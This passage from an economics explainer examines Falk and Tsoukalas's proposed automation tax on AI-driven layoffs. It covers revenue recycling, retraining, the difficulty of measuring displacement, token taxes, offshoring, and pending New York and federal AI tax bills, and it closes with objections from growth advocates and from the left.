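Falk and Tsoukalas prefer to spend the revenue on displaced workers, who get no compensation if it is returned to firms. If the government paid the 73.5 to the sector's current and former workers as a fixed basic income, their total income would be 602, compared with 381.5 in the race. They would spend half of the payment in the sector, so each firm would earn 93.7, slightly less than in the race. Owners would be no worse off than in the race if workers received 63 and the firms shared the other 10.5. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* also finds that how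 the revenue is returned materially affects which households gain.

The government could also spend the revenue on retraining. If this raised the income replacement rate from 0.30 to 0.50, the right tax would fall from 0.30 to 0.21. If the replacement rate reached 0.80, the right tax would be 0.09. Falk and Tsoukalas therefore describe the tax as potentially self-limiting. Revenue would also fall, from 73.5 to 67.5 and then to 36, which suits a temporary programme but not a permanent one. These reductions depend on retraining working during mass layoffs, and the evidence that it does is weak. Direct payments to displaced workers would raise the replacement rate more reliably.

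### When AI outperforms people at most work

In the post-labor limit, full automation is also the cooperative optimum, so there is no excess automation for the tax to correct. But cheap AI alone isn't enough to reach that limit. With the example's integration cost of 1, firms would automate 95% of their tasks even if AI were free, while the optimum would be 65% and the right tax would still be 0.30. With free AI, the optimum reaches 100% only when the integration cost falls to 0.65.

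Before that, there is a stage in which firms automate everything, although less would be better, and a small tax has no effect. At the original AI price and an integration cost of 0.50, the optimum is 70% automation. A tax of 0.30 brings firms down to that level, but a tax of 0.15 or less changes nothing, because full automation remains each firm's best choice. Falk and Tsoukalas's claim that even an imprecise tax helps doesn't apply here.

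The tax also doesn't become harmful when it no longer has a corrective role. At an integration cost of 0.35, a tax of 0.30 would leave every firm at full automation and raise 210 in revenue. A government that already had the tax could keep it for this revenue, as long as it didn't set the rate too high.

### What counts as an automated task

In the model, each task belongs to one worker, so the tax authority only has to count layoffs. In a real office, software might take over a tenth of each bookkeeper's work in a team of ten, and the firm might not replace one who retires. To decide whether the firm has automated her job, an official would have to know how many bookkeepers it would employ without the software.

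Falk and Tsoukalas answer that a tax authority, unlike a rival firm, can demand reports, inspect payrolls and audit purchases of AI. They are right about the powers, but records of what a firm bought and who left don't establish that the AI caused the job losses. Employers' own explanations would also become less reliable. Companies now have a reason to credit AI for job cuts, but a charge of 30% of the wage would give them a strong reason to blame anything else.

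New York may soon collect some of the necessary information. National Law Review reported in August that the state legislature had passed a bill requiring employers to disclose each year how AI affects hiring, layoffs, hours and tasks. The governor had not yet signed it.

#### Taxing AI use instead

AI use is easier to measure than displacement. Companies that sell AI models usually charge by the *token*, a small piece of text that a model reads or writes, so they already record use. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, made this argument in an article for The American Prospect. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) proposes a surcharge at the point of sale.

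A tax on use also applies to AI that helps people without replacing them. A charge of 0.30 on a task that costs 0.30 in AI would require a rate of 100%, and an accountant who used AI to check her own work would pay that rate too. If AI's price fell to 0.05 per task, the rate would have to rise to 600%, because the spending lost through a layoff doesn't fall with the price of AI. A fixed charge per token would avoid this problem, but two models can use very different numbers of tokens for the same job. In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* (2026), the economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin questioned whether officials could identify a single token and asked what counts as one robot.

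#### Paying firms to keep people

The government could also pay firms for tasks that people still do. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* shows that such a subsidy has the same effect on automation as a tax if it changes the payoff from automating the next task by the same amount. In the running example, a firm that received 0.30 for each task done by a person would lose 0.30 by automating one, so it would stop after automating 35% of its tasks. Officials would need only payroll records and would not have to decide why anyone left. But the subsidy would cost 136.5, while the tax would raise 73.5, and most of the subsidy would go to jobs that firms would have kept anyway.

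#### Firms that never hired

A start-up that relies on AI from its first day displaces none of its own workers. If the automation tax were charged on layoffs, the start-up would pay 0.30 per task while an established firm paid 0.60, and it could take the older firm's customers. The older firm would then lay people off because of falling sales, and it would owe no tax on those layoffs either. The workers would lose the same income as if their employer had automated their jobs.

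Falk and Tsoukalas don't address this problem, which is probably the most serious gap in their design, because the tax would favour the firms that employ the fewest people. A tax on AI use or a subsidy for human work would treat both firms alike, which is a good reason to choose either over a charge on layoffs.

### Moving automation abroad

Falk and Tsoukalas warn that a country acting alone could push automation offshore by taxing it. They suggest international coordination or border adjustments like those in carbon policy, where importers pay for emissions as domestic producers do.

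The risk of driving AI development abroad depends on what the government taxes. Companies can easily avoid a tax on data centres by building them elsewhere. Michel, in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas*, argues that very high taxes would move AI development abroad without stopping it. An employer taxed on each automated task, however, would owe the same amount wherever the data centre is.

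An employer could avoid the tax by buying the finished service from a foreign company that automates without paying it. A border adjustment would require officials to count automated tasks in another country. Carbon border adjustments started with a few materials, such as steel and cement, whose emissions engineers can measure or estimate, but nobody has a comparable method for counting automated tasks in bookkeeping or customer support.

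The employer could also send the job to a person abroad. Suppose a foreign worker costs 0.50. Without the tax, AI is cheaper at 0.30, but the tax raises its cost to 0.60. The firm can then save money by hiring the foreign worker, and the domestic worker loses her job without any automation. A border adjustment for automation would not cover this case.

### The cost of a wrong rate

The tax rate doesn't have to be exact, because the loss grows with the square of the gap between the actual rate and the right one. If the right rate is 0.30, any tax between zero and 0.60 is better for firms than none. The greater risk is that displaced workers recover more of their income than the government expected.

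The table shows what happens if the government sets a tax of 0.30 and returns the revenue to firms as a lump sum, for different income replacement rates:

| Actual income replacement rate (η) | Right tax | Change in firms' combined profit | Change in workers' income |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.30 | +31.5 | +147 |
| 0.65 | 0.15 | 0 | +73.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.11 | −9 | +52.5 |
| 1 | 0 | −31.5 | 0 |
| 1.2 | −0.09 (a subsidy) | −49.5 | −42 |

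If the income replacement rate is 0.75, the long-term figure in the Pennsylvania study of laid-off workers, the tax lowers profits but raises workers' income by more, so whether it is a mistake depends on whose income counts. If the replacement rate is 1.2, a subsidy would be right, and the tax hurts both workers and owners. Their combined loss is larger than the owners' gain when the tax is set correctly.

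Choi and Connell (2026), in *AI Deceleration (or Acceleration) by Taxation*, reach a similar conclusion with a different model. A fixed tax designed for AI that mostly replaces workers causes large losses if AI mostly makes them more productive, and a fixed subsidy has the opposite problem. They propose a national sales tax on AI use, with a rate that rises when real wages fall and becomes a subsidy when wages rise. An independent body would track wages or AI-related unemployment and adjust the rate.

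A flexible rate is a sensible response to this much uncertainty, but basing it on average wages could set it wrongly. If companies stopped hiring juniors, the average wage would rise because it would include fewer low-paid workers, and the rule could subsidise the technology that kept juniors from being hired. The income of displaced workers would be a better basis, though researchers need years to measure it.

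### Other economic reasons to slow automation

Several economists had argued for taxing automation before Falk and Tsoukalas, for reasons other than lost sales. In *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles study workers in routine jobs who are too old to change occupation. Robots lower their pay, and the government can't precisely compensate them because it sees only incomes, not skills. A robot tax supports their wages directly. In their calculations, the tax starts at about 5% and falls to zero as these workers retire, because younger people can choose occupations with robots in mind.

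Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning generalised this argument in 2023. If a technology widens the pay gap between groups, a small tax on it can reduce inequality with less economic loss than a higher income tax. Using estimates of how industrial robots affected American wages, they calculated an optimal tax of between 1% and 3.7% of a robot's value. They also found that the best tax may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality grows.

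*Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI and concludes that a government should start taxing it when people in cognitive jobs begin to consider switching to manual ones.

In Beraja and Zorzi's model, where displaced workers can't borrow, firms ignore that automation takes income from people when they need it most. The government should therefore slow automation considerably, even if it doesn't want to redistribute income.

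Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo emphasise "so-so" automation, which displaces workers without raising productivity much. Suppose a worker costs her employer $100, of which $25 is tax, and a machine costs $90, of which $5 is tax. The firm saves $10 by buying the machine, but the machine uses $85 of resources to replace work worth $75. Similar waste occurs when a firm automates a job because the job pays more than comparable work elsewhere, since part of the firm's saving is then the wage premium the worker loses.

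The tax rates in this example are close to those that Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Restrepo estimated for the United States in 2020. According to Michel, they put the effective tax at about 25% on labour and 5% on equipment and software. They preferred to make the two rates more equal, but also considered a tax of about 10% on automating tasks that people still do nearly as well. Michel considers their estimates unreliable. The Tax Foundation, a research group that favours low, neutral taxes, notes that firms can fully deduct wages but not always investment.

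| Argument | Reason to slow automation | Applies to a single firm? | Calculated policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falk and Tsoukalas | Rivals bear most of the lost sales | No | 30% of the wage in the running example |
| Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles | Older workers can't change occupation | Yes | About 5% at first, then falling to zero |
| Costinot and Werning | Income taxes are a costly way to reduce inequality | Yes | 1 to 3.7% of a robot's value |
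| Beraja and Zorzi | Displaced workers can't borrow | Yes | Much slower automation |
| Acemoglu and colleagues | Taxes and pay premiums make people look too expensive | Yes | More equal taxes, or about 10% on some automation |

Only Falk and Tsoukalas's argument depends on competition. That makes their contribution original but doesn't strengthen the case for a tax. The other arguments don't require demand to disappear, so they would hold even if lower interest rates replaced every dollar of lost spending. But they support much smaller taxes. A 5% tax on the AI in the running example would be 0.015 per task, a twentieth of Falk and Tsoukalas's rate.

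### What lawmakers and companies have proposed

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) includes taxes on data centres, chips, data and AI companies. Only four of the 34 are automation taxes that employers would pay: a robot tax, equal taxation of labour and capital, a layoff tax and a surcharge for displaced workers.

The New York State Assembly's *Robot Tax Act* (2025) comes closest to the tax Falk and Tsoukalas recommend. A company that replaced an employee with technology would pay a surcharge equal to all state and local taxes on her wages in her last year, including those she paid herself. For someone earning $52,000 outside New York City, that would be a single payment of roughly 5% of her annual wage. The bill covers machinery and ordinary software as well as AI, but it doesn't specify how to establish that technology replaced a person. BillTrack50 (2025), a legislative tracking service,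 listed it as in committee in January 2026.

A second New York bill, described in LegiPlex's *New York Senate Bill S01854* (2025), would add 2% to the tax on the business income of certain companies that use AI or displace too many workers with it. Because this is mostly a profit tax, it would have little effect on how many tasks a firm automates once the firm owes it.

The most detailed federal plan is the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, which Casar introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives with two other Democrats on 6 August 2026. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reported that large AI companies would pay the higher of 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services. According to PolicyRisk, both rates would rise once unemployment, including people who had given up looking for work, exceeded 5%.

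The money would pay for public jobs in fields such as housing and child care. Some companies run open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers, so there may be no sale to tax. According to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), such a company would owe the tax itself if it used the model to cut workforce costs. Officials would again have to decide whether AI had replaced someone.

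If AI companies passed the whole 3% tax on to their customers, an automated task in the running example would cost 0.009 more. Firms would automate 64% of their tasks instead of 65%. The tax would raise about 4, while workers would have lost 314.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic has suggested a similar 3% tax on revenue from the use of AI models, according to Osmonbekov. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay 10% on its token use, a rate that would reduce automation to 62% in the example. Bill Gates wants to tax both tokens and robots because he thinks current taxes encourage companies to replace people. OnLabor, a blog about labour law, explains this view by comparing the price of tokens to a wage for machine labour.

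The table translates the main proposals into the running example:

| Proposal | Charge per automated task | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Falk and Tsoukalas's tax | 0.30 | Academic proposal |
| New York robot tax | About 0.05, paid once | In committee in January 2026 |
| New York surcharge on business income | Almost none | Introduced in January 2025 |
| Casar's AI tax | 0.009 at the starting rate | Referred to two House committees in August 2026 |
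| Sanders's tax in company stock | None | Referred to a Senate committee in June 2026 |

Senator Bernie Sanders' bill would take half the stock of the largest AI companies in a one-time tax and put it into a public fund, according to Thomson Reuters' *Sanders calls for tax on systemically important AI activity payable in equity*. FastDemocracy's *S 4825* (2026) lists no action on the bill after it was referred to the Finance Committee on 18 June. OpenAI's Sam Altman has agreed that the public should have a stake in AI companies, Osmonbekov reported. The stock tax would share AI's profits without making it more expensive to automate another task.

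Other Democrats would tax AI's infrastructure or the technology industry's profits. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* describes Senator Ron Wyden's draft tax on the receipts of data-centre operators and Representative Andrea Salinas's bill to charge the operators one cent per kilowatt-hour. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly’s labor-focused ‘AI Horizon Fund’* (2026) reports on Senator Mark Kelly's legislation, which would use technology companies' profits to address job losses. A tax on data centres affects automation only through the price of computing, and it applies equally whether the AI designs drugs or replaces clerks.

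Any federal bill that Congress hasn't passed by the end of its current term in January 2027 will lapse. The public seems more willing than lawmakers to tax automation. Ramzanali cites a June poll in which 69% of working-class voters supported taxing large corporations that replace workers with AI.

In July, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a four-sentence statement titled "We Must Act Now". They asked leaders to create incentives, guardrails and institutions that steer AI towards complementing people, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). An automation tax could be one such incentive, but signing the statement didn't commit anyone to supporting one.

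### The objection from growth

*Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), published by ITIF, a think tank that promotes innovation, argues that automation lowers prices, which increases consumption and investment until companies need more workers. It concludes that the government should help people change jobs instead of slowing the technology. A commentary in Fortune (2026) also objects that taxes on tokens or computing power would penalise companies for adopting new technology.

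If ITIF is right about jobs, displaced workers will recover most of their income, and the formula will give a small or negative tax. But ITIF's argument is about the long run, and workers could lose years of income before new jobs appear.

The effect on innovation is harder to dismiss because Falk and Tsoukalas leave it out. A firm that automates early makes mistakes that others learn from, and its purchases help pay for better AI. If each automated task gave other firms knowledge worth 0.30, that benefit would cancel the harm from lost sales, and the right tax would be zero. Nobody has measured this benefit for AI, so there is no good reason to assume it is zero or as large as 0.30.

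Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues that workers would end up paying a tax on computing. Investors would put their money elsewhere until equipment earned its usual return again, and workers with less equipment would produce and earn less. That is plausible for people whom AI makes more productive, but the tax should have the opposite effect on people who compete with AI. In the running example, automation stops being profitable when the wage falls to about 0.32 without the tax and 0.63 with it, so workers could keep their jobs at about twice the pay.

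Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *The future of tax policy*, distinguish AI services that consumers buy from AI that firms use to produce something else. Economists usually prefer to tax only what consumers buy, because a tax on a firm's inputs distorts how it produces. Falk and Tsoukalas's tax falls on an input, but it is meant to correct an externality, which is the standard exception to this rule. The exception does not cover a tax meant only to raise revenue. Tracy Gordon and Elena Patel, in the Tax Policy Center's *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*, argue that a specific tax on AI would do far less than its supporters hope. They prefer to reform how the government taxes capital in general.

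### The objection from the left

John Ganz, who writes the newsletter Unpopular Front, calls the tax a "kind of milquetoast" response to a deep problem. He thinks *The AI Layoff Trap* restates, in conventional economics, Karl Marx's idea that competition forces firms to act against their common interest. In his view, society should decide together how fast to automate, how much capacity to build and what happens to displaced workers.

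The model supports him less than he suggests. Its tax closes the over-automation gap, and a larger one could reduce automation to any lower level. At 0.475 per task, firms would automate only 17.5% of tasks, and at 0.65 they wouldn't automate any. Society could therefore choose the total amount of automation and let each firm decide which tasks to automate, since firms usually know this better than a planning body would.

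But Ganz has a point about the tax's goal. Falk and Tsoukalas set the tax to maximise profits, and at that rate the sector's workers still lose almost a quarter of their income. The formula can't determine how much more they should keep, because that is a political choice.

Ganz also draws on the economist James Crotty, who argued that firms often invest heavily for fear of falling behind, even when they doubt that the investment will be profitable. *The AI Layoff Trap* assumes that firms know exactly how much automation will save them, so its model can't show whether they are building too many data centres or buying AI that doesn't work. An automation tax wouldn't prevent this waste, because a firm can overspend on AI without replacing anyone. Public coordination might, but officials would have to judge the technology better than the companies building it, and Ganz acknowledges that countries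 also fear falling behind one another.
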